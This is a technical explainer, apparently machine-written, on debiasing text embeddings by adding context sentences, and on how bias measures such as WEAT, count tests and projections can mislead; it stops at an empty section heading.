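# Context injection for debiasing text embeddings, and how to test whether it works

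## Text embeddings and the stereotypes they carry

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text. Programs use these vectors to compare texts. Two passages on the same subject should get similar vectors even if they share few words. The models that produce the vectors learn both meanings and stereotypes from large amounts of human writing, so the vector for "nurse" is usually closer to the vectors of words for women than to those of words for men. Since 2016 researchers have tried to weaken such associations, mostly by altering the vectors or retraining the model. Context injection changes the text instead. The user adds a sentence such as "This person's gender is unknown" and embeds the longer text.

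### From text to vector

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how an embedding model turns text into a vector. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then computes a vector for each token based on that token and the ones around it. Finally, pooling merges the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. A single word and a long passage therefore become vectors of the same length, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers.

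The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An invented example with three coordinates shows the arithmetic.

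| Word | Vector | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (12, 5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| man | (12, −5, 0) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| nurse | (6, 2, 3) | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| receptionist | (6, 3, 2) | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| engineer | (6, −2, −3) | 0.68 | 0.90 |

For "nurse" and "woman", the sum of products is 72 + 10 + 0 = 82 and the lengths are 7 and 13, so the cosine similarity is 82/91, or 0.90. All five words have a large first coordinate because they all refer to people. The second coordinate separates "woman" from "man", and it makes the similarity of "nurse" to "woman" 0.22 higher than its similarity to "man". In a real model, no single coordinate has such a clear meaning.

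Developers arrive at useful vectors through contrastive training, which pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe the usual material: questions with their answers, titles with the articles under them, posts with their comments, sentences with their paraphrases. For a text *x*, a related text *y*⁺ and a number of unrelated texts *y*ᵢ⁻, training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

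$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is normally cosine similarity, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the formula penalizes a wrong text that scores almost as high as the right one. For example, *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which describes a search model for Persian, uses a temperature of 0.05 and takes the other documents in the same training batch as the unrelated texts. At that temperature, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity gives the right document about seven times the weight of a wrong one.

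The formula does not distinguish connections that hold by definition from those that hold by habit. If texts about nurses tend to appear beside texts that contain "she", training can pull the two together just as it pulls a question towards its answer. The choice of pairs also determines what counts as "similar". Baidya found that models trained to match paraphrases, despite scoring well on similarity tests, did much worse at finding documents than models trained for search.

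The main uses of embeddings rely on comparing texts. A search engine embeds its documents in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the documents most similar to the query. Clustering programs group texts whose vectors lie close together, and classifiers take the vector as input when they sort customer messages by mood or topic. Many chatbots also use embeddings for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds a few passages and the language model writes its answer from them. Since only the top few passages reach the language model, a small change in similarity can decide whether a text is among them.

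### What counts as bias

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) drew the distinction on which most later work rests, between words that refer to a gender by definition and words that don't. The vectors of words like "mother", "brother" and "businesswoman" should reflect the gender in their definitions, and an embedding that placed "mother" no nearer to "woman" than to "man" would be a worse embedding. Words like "nurse" and "flight attendant" refer to no gender, so the sign of bias is a difference between their distances to "woman" and to "man". Closeness to "woman" alone is not enough, because nurses are people and "nurse" lies fairly close to "man" as well.

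The same paper gives a hypothetical example of the harm. A search for a computer science doctoral student at a university could return two web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the vectors for computing terms are closer to those for male names than to those for female names, John's page ranks higher. This could happen even if nobody meant to discriminate and the query didn't mention gender.

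Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings trained on Google News articles. Word embeddings are an older kind of text embedding that gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction, which they called the gender direction, accounted for most of the variation in these differences. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards the male end. Occupations' positions along this direction correlated moderately with the stereotypes that US crowd workers reported (rank correlation of 0.51).

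A second line of evidence came from adapting the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which replaces reaction time with cosine similarity and compares two sets of words by their closeness to two other sets. On word vectors from a large crawl of the web, they reproduced every human association they tried, including those between flowers and pleasantness and between female names and family. However, in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi ran the test on six open-source sets of word vectors and found no significant evidence that the vectors associated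 men with work and women with home.

Caliskan and colleagues also found that the lean of 50 occupation words towards female terms correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. Much of what looks like prejudice in the vectors is therefore also a fairly accurate record of the labour market. A historian may want that record, but someone ranking job applicants should not use it. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a 2016 draft of the same study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan argued that prejudice differs from other learned regularities only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can identify it unaided. On that view, someone has to decide which words should be neutral for each application.

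Models that embed whole texts are now used for much of the same work, and their gender associations are less regular. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, compared occupation words with "woman" and "man", and again with "girl" and "boy", in nine commercial and open models. Caring and household jobs mostly leaned female, and leadership jobs mostly leaned male. The size of the lean varied widely, with score differences from about −0.02 to 0.02 in Voyage AI's model and from about −0.2 to 0.5 in msmarco-distilbert, an open search model. The direction also varied between models. "CEO" leaned female in the models from OpenAI and Meta, and "sheriff" was among the most female words in a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, perhaps because the version tested was built for Chinese. In Cohere's model, the choice of word pair reversed some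 results, with "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" nearer to "man" than to "woman" but nearer to "girl" than to "boy".

These figures are raw differences in similarity, so a model whose similarities all fall within a narrow band will produce small differences however stereotyped it is. In Meta's Llama 2, every occupation leaned female, with "construction worker" among the strongest, which the familiar stereotype cannot explain. This suggests that the female words were closer than the male words to everything in that model, which is a reason to compare occupations with one another before reading much into any one occupation's lean.

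### Earlier remedies and their limits

The oldest remedy removes the gender direction from the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues' version, called hard debiasing, subtracts the part of each gender-neutral word's vector that lies along the gender direction, then rescales the vector. It also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. In the invented example above, the subtraction sets the second coordinate of "nurse" to zero, and its similarity to both "woman" and "man" becomes 0.83. On the Google News vectors, the share of automatically generated analogies that crowd workers judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%, with almost no loss on standard tests of quality. The method depends on a list of gender-specific words to leave unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew up 218 such words and used a classifier to extend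 the list to 6,449, so a stereotyped word that the classifier wrongly added would keep its bias.

Retraining became prominent when models began to compute new word vectors for every sentence. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, point out that a word's bias in such models depends on the sentence around it, so there is no fixed table of vectors to correct. They instead fine-tuned the model, which means training a finished model a little further. One part of their training objective pushes the vectors of occupation words towards a right angle with those of gendered words, and another keeps the model close to its original state in sentences that contain gendered words. In RoBERTa, a widely used language model, this reduced effect sizes on three sentence-level association tests from 1.21, 1.34 and 1.01 to 0.51, 0.15 and 0.02, but it also lowered the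 average score on five language tasks from 80.6 to 68.7. BERT, a related model, lost less than one point on the tasks but kept more of its bias.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, retrained the embedding model with a more limited aim. They objected that earlier methods remove all gender information, even where it belongs in the text. For example, the vector of a passage about a father raising a child should still show that the passage concerns a father. They trained the model only to place "he is a teacher" and "she is a teacher" equally far from a neutral version of the sentence. To get enough examples, they had language models write male, female and neutral versions of about 43,000 texts.

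*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) raised the objection, which still applies to all of this work, that reducing measured bias can leave gender associations elsewhere in the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg examined hard debiasing and a method by Zhao and colleagues that trains word vectors from scratch to confine gender to one coordinate. Both methods greatly reduce bias as measured along the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had been most biased beforehand and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters still matched the words' former gender lean with 92.5% accuracy after hard debiasing and 85.6% after the retraining method. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could predict the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively.

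The three-coordinate example shows why. Without the second coordinate, "nurse" is no nearer to "woman" than to "man". But its similarity to "receptionist" is 0.99 and its similarity to "engineer" only 0.60, because the third coordinate still separates the jobs as before. Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is most likely to arise from these remaining associations, for instance when a program that screens CVs learns to favour one cluster of words even if it never processes "he" or "she". Their experiments concern an older kind of word vector, but the point applies to any remedy judged only by similarity to gendered words, including context injection.

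Later work has supported these criticisms more than it has resolved them. Dwyer and colleagues could still train a classifier to predict a word's bias from its vector after hard debiasing. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called it "largely an open problem" to remove gender so thoroughly that even flexible, nonlinear classifiers cannot recover it, and *KINDER* (2026) notes that the guarantees of existing projection methods often cover only certain kinds of classifier. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a method that improved on an earlier one in a test on short biographies, where the aim is to hide a person's gender and keep the profession. With vectors from a LLaMA model, classifiers could still guess gender correctly about 63% of the time and profession about 81% of the time. At the same level of gender leakage, the earlier method let classifiers guess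 profession correctly only 66% to 74% of the time.

All these remedies require a lot from the user. Retraining requires the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, which the owners of many commercial models do not release. Customers send text through a paid interface and get a vector back. Choosing an open model instead can reduce quality. In Baidya's comparison, a commercial model of this kind gave the best search results. Users can remove a direction from vectors they buy, but they must assemble word lists, estimate a direction for each model and each social group, and decide which texts to exempt. Adding a sentence to the text requires none of this preparation. Users can do it through any interface that accepts text, use the same wording for every model, and add the sentence only to texts where gender should not count.

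## How context is added and how it can change the vector

Context injection requires only a template and an extra sentence. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, introduced the method and tested it on 19 models. For an occupation, the baseline text reads "I want to find information about a person. This person's profession is nurse." Uriot wrote three longer versions by adding either the debiasing context "This person's gender is unknown" or one of two affirmative contexts, "This person is a woman" or "This person is a man". The model embeds each version, and cosine similarity measures how close each vector is to those of group words such as "she" and "he". Uriot repeated this for 48 occupations, and used the same pattern, with the same opening sentence, to test whether models associate character traits with being old or young and ethnic groups with being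 poor or wealthy.

| | Gender | Age | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence of the baseline text | This person's profession is nurse. | This person's character trait is stubborn. | This person is of Greek ethnicity. |
| Debiasing context | This person's gender is unknown. | This person's age is unknown. | This person's social status is unknown. |
| Affirmative context, first group | This person is a woman. | This person is old. | This person is poor. |
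| Affirmative context, second group | This person is a man. | This person is young. | This person is wealthy. |

The method is based on the idea that a good model should represent what a text means. Uriot argues that "This person is a nurse" may lean female, but that the lean should disappear once the text adds that the person could be a man or a woman. For comparison, the affirmative contexts show whether a model responds to a plain statement of gender at all.

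This reasoning is questionable because the baseline text already doesn't specify the person's gender, and the debiasing context therefore adds no new fact. Most nurses are women, so a nurse of unknown gender is more likely to be a woman. A model that captured both meaning and likelihood could represent the sentence correctly and still produce a vector that leans somewhat toward women. The user wants the vector to treat both genders alike, but the added context doesn't include that instruction.

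### From added words to a changed vector

Added words affect the vector through attention and through pooling. Attention is the step in which a transformer updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *v*ⱼ is the information that token *j* passes on, and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ, which sum to 1, set how much of it reaches token *i*. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) point out in *Lend Me Your Eyes* that no other operation in a transformer moves information between positions. The word "unknown" can therefore change the vector of the token "nurse" only through these weights.

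Pooling then turns the token vectors into one. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, write the common methods as a single weighted sum:

$$e=\sum_j w_j\,h_j$$

In this formula, *h*ⱼ is the final vector of token *j*. Averaging gives each of the *n* tokens a weight of 1/*n*, while last-token pooling gives the last token a weight of 1 and the others 0. A third method puts all the weight on a special token, often called CLS, at the start of the text. Among Uriot's models, all-mpnet-base-v2 uses averaging and bge-large-en-v1.5 uses the CLS token.

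With averaging, the added sentence changes the text's vector even if attention has no effect, because its tokens are included in the average. In an example using the invented vectors from the previous section, the added sentence has as many tokens as the baseline text, so the new vector is halfway between the old one and the average of the added tokens. The table gives each job's similarity to "woman" minus its similarity to "man".

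| Average of the added tokens | "nurse" | "engineer" |
|---|---|---|
| no added sentence | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| (6, 4, 0) | 0.34 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the added sentence has no gender lean, so it only dilutes the lean of both jobs, which drops by almost half. A sentence about the person's favourite colour might do the same. *NV-Embed* (2024) lists this kind of dilution among the general weaknesses of averaging. In the third row, the added sentence leans female, as a sentence about gender might if texts that discuss gender mention women more often. Both jobs then lean female, although the sentence names neither group.

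### Reading direction and the order of sentences

In BERT and similar models, each token's vector can reflect the whole text. Many newer embedders started out as general language models that read from left to right. With this causal attention, each token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it, as *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (2024) explains. Developers usually take the last token's vector because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text. E5-mistral and Qwen3-Embedding both work this way, and Uriot also used the last token for five general language models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

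In a left-to-right model, the order of the sentences determines what "unknown" can affect. Uriot puts the debiasing context last, so the tokens of the baseline text have the same vectors as they would without it, and only the tokens that follow can combine "nurse" with "unknown". If the context comes first, the model can use "gender is unknown" when it computes the vector for "nurse". Last-token pooling can draw on both sentences in either order, but *NV-Embed* warns that this pooling method may rely too heavily on the end of the text, which could give extra influence to a context placed last.

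Averaging in a left-to-right model makes the limit of a trailing context exact. If *e* is the average over the *n* tokens of the baseline text and *c* the average over the *m* added tokens, the new vector is

$$e'=\frac{n\,e+m\,c}{n+m}$$

The added sentence can outweigh the stereotype in *e* but can't remove it from the tokens that carry it. SGPT, an older left-to-right embedder, takes an average that gives later tokens more weight, so a context as long as the baseline text would receive about three quarters of the total weight if it came last and about one quarter if it came first.

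Order still matters to some extent in models that read in both directions, though it should matter less because the vector for "nurse" can reflect "unknown" wherever "unknown" appears. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared the new vectors with the originals. When the insertion made up a fifth of the text, the average similarity in models that encode position by rotating vectors was 0.82 for insertions at the start and 0.97 for insertions at the end. In models that instead penalize attention between distant tokens, the figures were 0.98 and nearly 1.00. Early sentences still had more influence after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the effect did not come from writers putting the main point first.

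It is unclear how far this applies to texts as short as Uriot's. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found that a model with first-token pooling paid most attention to the opening block of 128 tokens, but all three of Uriot's sentences would fit inside that block. The cause is also disputed. *LMK > CLS* (2026) traces the preference to first-token pooling combined with rotary position encoding, and says training on short texts strengthens it. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) instead points to the training data, because one base model came to favour whichever part of the text its training data had emphasized, under all four pooling methods tried. Users therefore can't tell from a model's design alone where the context works best, and have to try both orders.

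### Adding context to queries or to documents

In a search system, the context can be added to the query, the stored documents, or both. Uriot's retrieval test adds it only to the query, with the slightly different wording "This person's gender is not known". This takes less computation, because a new context requires only one new query vector, whereas changing the documents means embedding the whole collection again. It is also less targeted, because the same altered query vector is compared with every document, and any stereotype in the documents' own vectors remains.

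Adding the sentence to documents changes their vectors directly, but it has less influence on longer documents. Uriot's five added words make up 28% of the longer text. If the vector is an average over tokens, a six-token sentence added to a 500-token CV would have little more than 1% of the weight. Any "she", "he" or first name also stays in the CV, whereas some other methods delete names. Adding the sentence to both queries and documents gives them all some words in common, which will tend to raise all similarities and may reduce the differences that a search relies on.

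Developers of embedders face the same choice when they add task instructions. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the instruction to the query and leaves documents unchanged. INSTRUCTOR, the model introduced in *One Embedder, Any Task* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022), takes instructions for both queries and documents. In a search task, for example, queries get "Represent the Wikipedia question for retrieving supporting documents" and documents get a different one.

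### Statements and instructions

Uriot's debiasing context is a statement about the person, but a user could instead write an instruction, such as "Ignore gender". The distinction matters little for a model trained without instructions, because it embeds either sentence as more text. Luo and Chatziafratis make the same point about questions placed in the input of such models.

Instruction-trained embedders seem better suited to the second form. They are trained contrastively on texts paired with task descriptions, so the same text can get different vectors for different purposes. Su and colleagues trained INSTRUCTOR on 330 datasets with such descriptions. The instruction comes before the text, and INSTRUCTOR averages only over the text's own tokens. The instruction can therefore change the vector through attention, but its tokens don't dilute the average as those of a sentence added to the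 text would. Uriot's list includes a more recent model of this type, multilingual-e5-large-instruct.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, distinguish these models from a simpler kind that accepts only fixed labels, such as "query:" or "clustering:", in front of the text. They also found that capturing the structure of one model's vectors for the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts took about 38 dimensions with instructions for judging sentence similarity and about 11 with instructions for clustering. An instruction can thus rearrange the whole set of vectors, so a comparison of texts with and without a debiasing context should use the same task instruction for both.

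However, developers trained these models on instructions that name tasks. INSTRUCTOR's format has places for the domain, the type of text and the objective, but none for an attribute to leave out. In Qwen3-Embedding, the instruction defines what should count as similar. "Ignore gender" fits neither pattern, and a model that has learned to bring out a topic or an emotion hasn't necessarily learned to suppress something else. Demonstrating the intended behaviour isn't an easy solution either, because examples in the prompt generally don't help embedders that lack special training for them, according to *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

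Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that, because every text in a task gets the same instruction, the model learns in training to shift all of the task's vectors in the same way instead of picking out the relevant words in each text. If they are right, "Ignore gender" could shift the vectors for "nurse" and "engineer" in the same way and leave the difference between them largely intact.

### Why a neutral sentence may fail

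An affirmative context is easy for a model to reflect. The word "woman" is close to "she" and "mother", so even a crude mixture of word meanings would move the vector in the right direction. The debiasing context is harder to reflect because it mentions gender and then says that the gender is unknown. The vector may reflect the mention of gender but not the statement that it is unknown.

Two findings make this plausible. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, found that the similarity of two sentences depends more on the nouns they share than on what the sentences say about them. "This person's gender is unknown" contains the noun "gender". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most of the general-purpose embedders tested failed to place a sentence much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

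*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from all-mpnet-base-v2. The model gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 to a sentence saying there is no doubt about it. A sentence saying there is not enough evidence, the closest parallel to "unknown", scored 0.72. In a search test built from pairs of contrasting queries, the model ranked the documents correctly for both queries in only 8% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Further training on examples of negation and hedging raised this to 41%. The weakness can therefore be partly fixed, but only by changing the model, which context injection is meant to avoid.

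An instruction can sometimes change which words dominate a text's vector. Nie and colleagues give an example using LLM2Vec, an embedder based on a large language model. Without an instruction, "I really enjoyed the movie last night" was closer to a sentence about not enjoying the movie (similarity 0.82) than to one about having a great time at a film (0.72). With an instruction to classify the emotion, the similarities became 0.81 and 0.83, reversing the order. This is only one example, and it depends on a text's vector lining up with its key words, a pattern the researchers did not generally find in smaller models. The same effect could help or hinder debiasing. The instruction to classify emotion made emotion more prominent, so an instruction that mentions gender could make gender more prominent too.

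The failure does not necessarily mean that the model ignores the qualifying word completely. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text side of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept changed its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but barely lowered the match with images that showed the concept. "Not a" gave a stronger signal in the vector than "without a" or "no". If text embedders behave similarly, "unknown" may change the vector in a way that similarity to "she" and "he" doesn't measure, and "not known" may have a different effect from "unknown".

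## Measures of bias and what each can miss

Cosine similarity compares two texts. A stereotype is a pattern across many texts, so researchers combine many similarities into a single score. Each way of combining them leaves something out, and adding a sentence of context can change the score without changing the stereotype.

### The association difference and the stereotype gap

Most scores start from the association difference, which is a text's mean similarity to the words for one group minus its mean similarity to the words for the other. For a tested word *a* and group words *T*₁ (here female) and *T*₂ (male), it is

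$$d(a)=\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{t\in T_1}\cos(a,t)-\frac{1}{|T_2|}\sum_{t\in T_2}\cos(a,t)$$

A positive value means the text leans female. When the tested word is in a sentence, *a* is the vector of the whole text. Uriot used 20 group words for each gender, including "she" and "bride" for female and "he" and "groom" for male.

The stereotype gap is the mean association difference for the female-typed jobs (*A*₁) minus the mean for the male-typed jobs (*A*₂). It compares occupations with one another because some models place nearly every text closer to the female words.

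Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, rewrote the association difference in a way that shows what it measures. Scale every group word's vector to length 1, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages for the two groups. Then

$$d(a)=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert\,\cos(a,\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

The association difference is therefore a position along a single line from the average male word to the average female word. Its largest possible value is the distance between the two averages, which varies by model. Schröder and colleagues report 0.198 for distilroberta-base and 1.123 for bert-large-uncased, so an association difference of 0.05 would be about 25% of the maximum in the first model and 4% in the second. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the same list includes a value above 2, which the definition rules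 out. But the formula alone shows that raw differences from two models are not on the same scale.

### WEAT

Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT on the association difference. Their test statistic is the sum of *d*(*a*) over *A*₁ minus the sum over *A*₂. For sets of equal size, this is the stereotype gap multiplied by the number of words in each set. The effect size divides the gap by the standard deviation of all the association differences:

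$$\text{effect size}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A_1}d(a)-\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A_2}d(a)}{\operatorname{std}_{a\in A_1\cup A_2}\,d(a)}$$

The division removes the model's scale. When *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the same size, the result lies between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 when all the words in *A*₁ share one value and all the words in *A*₂ share a lower one.

A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce such a gap. It pools the tested words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger statistic than the original. One of Caliskan and colleagues' tests compared eight words for mathematics with eight for the arts, which allows 12,870 splits. The arts words were closer to the female words, with an effect size of 1.06 and a p-value of 0.01. Caliskan and colleagues warn against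 reading these numbers like those of a psychological experiment, because the "subjects" are words, not people.

Uriot's occupation lists differ in length, with 18 female-typed and 30 male-typed jobs. The permutation test still works if every split keeps those sizes and compares means instead of sums. Caliskan and colleagues call the tested words "targets" and the group words "attributes", while Uriot reverses the two labels.

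### Counting the words on each side

Uriot kept the association differences but replaced the effect size with two counts. The first, *k*₁, is the number of tested words that lie nearer to their stereotyped group. The second, *k*₂, is the number that lie nearer to *T*₁, whatever their stereotype:

$$k_1=\#\{a\in A_1: d(a)>0\}+\#\{a\in A_2: d(a)<0\}$$

$$k_2=\#\{a\in A_1: d(a)>0\}+\#\{a\in A_2: d(a)>0\}$$

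For the baseline text, a binomial test compares *k*₁ with half the number of words, the count expected if each word were equally likely to fall on either side. With 48 occupations, a count of 31 gives a p-value of 0.03 and a count of 30 gives 0.056. A slight shift of one occupation across the midpoint can therefore decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The test also assumes that the words are independent, which is doubtful for pairs like "nanny" and "childcare provider".

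The bigger problem is the fixed midpoint. If a model places every text nearer to the female words, *k*₁ is 18 out of 48, or 0.38. That looks like a slight reversal of the stereotype, even though the model could still rank the occupations in perfectly stereotyped order. Four of Uriot's 19 models have exactly this baseline score for gender.

For the debiasing context, Uriot first tests whether *k*₁ differs from one half in either direction. If it is significantly low, Uriot then tests whether *k*₂ exceeds 18 out of 48, its value when every occupation lies on its stereotyped side. A high *k*₂ indicates over-compensation, Uriot's term for a debiasing context that moves texts towards the disadvantaged group. Because the lists are unequal, however, *k*₁ is still 18 when all 48 texts lean female. The two-sided p-value is then 0.11, so the first test would not lead to the second, even though Uriot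 designed the second test for this case. Uriot evidently applied it anyway, since the published results mark such cases as significant.

Those results show the larger of the two counts, and Uriot treats a share of 0.5 as ideal, which is a demanding target. The two counts add up to 30 plus twice the number of female-typed jobs that lean female. If all 18 female-typed jobs still lean female, the sum is 66, so the larger count is at least 33 and the reported share is at least 0.69. A share of 0.5 requires at least nine of the 18 to lean male. Even if every occupation fell on a random side, the larger share would average about 0.55. A score of 0.69 can therefore come from texts in which the male-typed jobs split evenly between the two sides, which is a large change from a strong stereotype.

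### Projection onto a gender direction

Another measure places the occupations along a gender direction. Uriot, like Bolukbasi and colleagues, derived this direction from the differences between paired words. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the first principal component, which accounts for the most variation in these differences. Uriot found that another component sometimes separated the two groups better, and therefore added a check.

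The check uses the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen word for one gender lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen word for the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the direction separates the two groups completely. Uriot takes the component with the highest AUC and treats the bias measure as unreliable if that AUC is below 0.8. Uriot computes and tests the components on the same pairs, so 0.8 is easier to reach than it would be with new pairs.

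Uriot then projects the tested texts onto the chosen direction and correlates their positions with human ratings. Ten volunteers rated each occupation from 0 (female) to 1 (male), and Uriot averaged their answers. A strong correlation means the model orders the occupations much as the volunteers did. This measure accounts for how strongly each occupation leans male or female, which the count ignores, and it doesn't require dividing the occupations into two types.

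To judge significance, Uriot compares the correlation with those from 10,000 random directions. This is stricter than a textbook test because caring jobs resemble one another in many ways besides gender, so even a random direction may separate them from technical jobs and match the ratings fairly well. For one of Uriot's models, a correlation of 0.44 was not significant even at the 10% level, although a textbook test on a few dozen words would give a p-value below 0.01. However, Uriot's formula counts only positive correlations from the random directions. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so counting negative ones too would roughly double the p-values.

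A correlation depends only on the occupations' positions relative to one another, so it would stay the same if every occupation moved the same distance towards the female end of the gender direction. Direct bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues' summary score, could change a great deal under the same shift. In its simplest form, it is the average absolute cosine between the occupation words and the gender direction, and it was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors.

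These scores all depend on similar information. In Schröder and colleagues' formula, the association difference is also a projection, but onto the difference between the group averages instead of a principal component. Agreement between WEAT, the count and the projection measure is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. All three could also miss the associations that Gonen and Goldberg found outside the gender direction.

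### What an added sentence can do to the numbers

An added sentence can change the association differences in three basic ways. It can cause a common shift, moving every text by the same amount towards one group. It can shrink the stereotype gap by moving female-typed and male-typed jobs towards each other. It can also cause compression, in which the shared words make all the texts more alike and every difference shrinks by the same factor, whatever the sentence means.

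In the earlier example of averaged token vectors, an added sentence that leaned female produced both compression and a common shift. The definitions show why. Let *e* be the vector of the baseline text, *c* the average of the added tokens, and *w* their share of the longer text. If attention has no effect, the new vector is *e*′ = (1 − *w*)*e* + *wc*, and its association difference is

$$d(e')=\frac{(1-w)\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert e'\rVert}\,d(e)+\frac{w\lVert c\rVert}{\lVert e'\rVert}\,d(c)$$

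The first term is the compression and the second is the common shift. If the vectors for different occupations have similar lengths, both terms affect them all almost equally. If *w* is 28%, as in Uriot's gender template, and *e* and *c* have similar lengths and directions, the first factor is about 0.72, so the raw stereotype gap would fall by roughly a quarter even if the added sentence had nothing to do with gender.

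The table below applies these patterns to four occupations with invented association differences. "Nurse" and "receptionist" form *A*₁, and "engineer" and "mechanic" form *A*₂. The last column gives the size of the correlation between the association differences and invented human ratings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9.

| | nurse | receptionist | engineer | mechanic | Stereotype gap | Effect size | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | Correlation |
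|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline text | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Common shift of 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 2 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Compression by half | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 1.84 | 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Each job moves 0.05 towards the other type | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 1.11 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Jobs of one type become identical | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |

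The common shift lowers *k*₁ from four to two, the value expected without bias in Uriot's test, although "nurse" is as far from "mechanic" as before. *k*₁ is also two in the fourth row, where the stereotype is actually weaker, so of the two counts, only *k*₂ differs between the cases. The shift doesn't change the effect size or the correlation.

Compression has the opposite pattern. It halves the raw gap but leaves the effect size, both counts and the correlation unchanged. A common shift and compression together replace each *d* with α*d* + β, where α is positive. Subtracting one mean from another cancels β, and α multiplies both the gap and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. Schröder and colleagues use the same property of standardized values in one of their proofs. The p-value of the permutation test doesn't change either, because the gap changes in the same proportion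 for every split.

Whether these changes matter depends on how the embeddings are used. A search engine ranks documents by the order of their similarities, so if all differences shrink by half, the same documents stay on top, but a program that accepts every text above a fixed similarity could return different results. A common shift can change the labels when a program labels each text by its nearer group word, but it doesn't change which occupation is the most female.

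Standardized scores can also miss a real improvement. If a context halved the gender lean of every text and left all other information intact, the scores would match those in the compression row, and the effect size would not improve. In the last row, the effect size rises to its maximum because the jobs within each type have become identical, even though the gap falls by more than half. The scores in the table can't distinguish a real reduction from compression. Doing so requires a paired comparison of the same occupations with the debiasing context and with a placebo context, which is a sentence of similar length about something else.

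### Dependence on the chosen words

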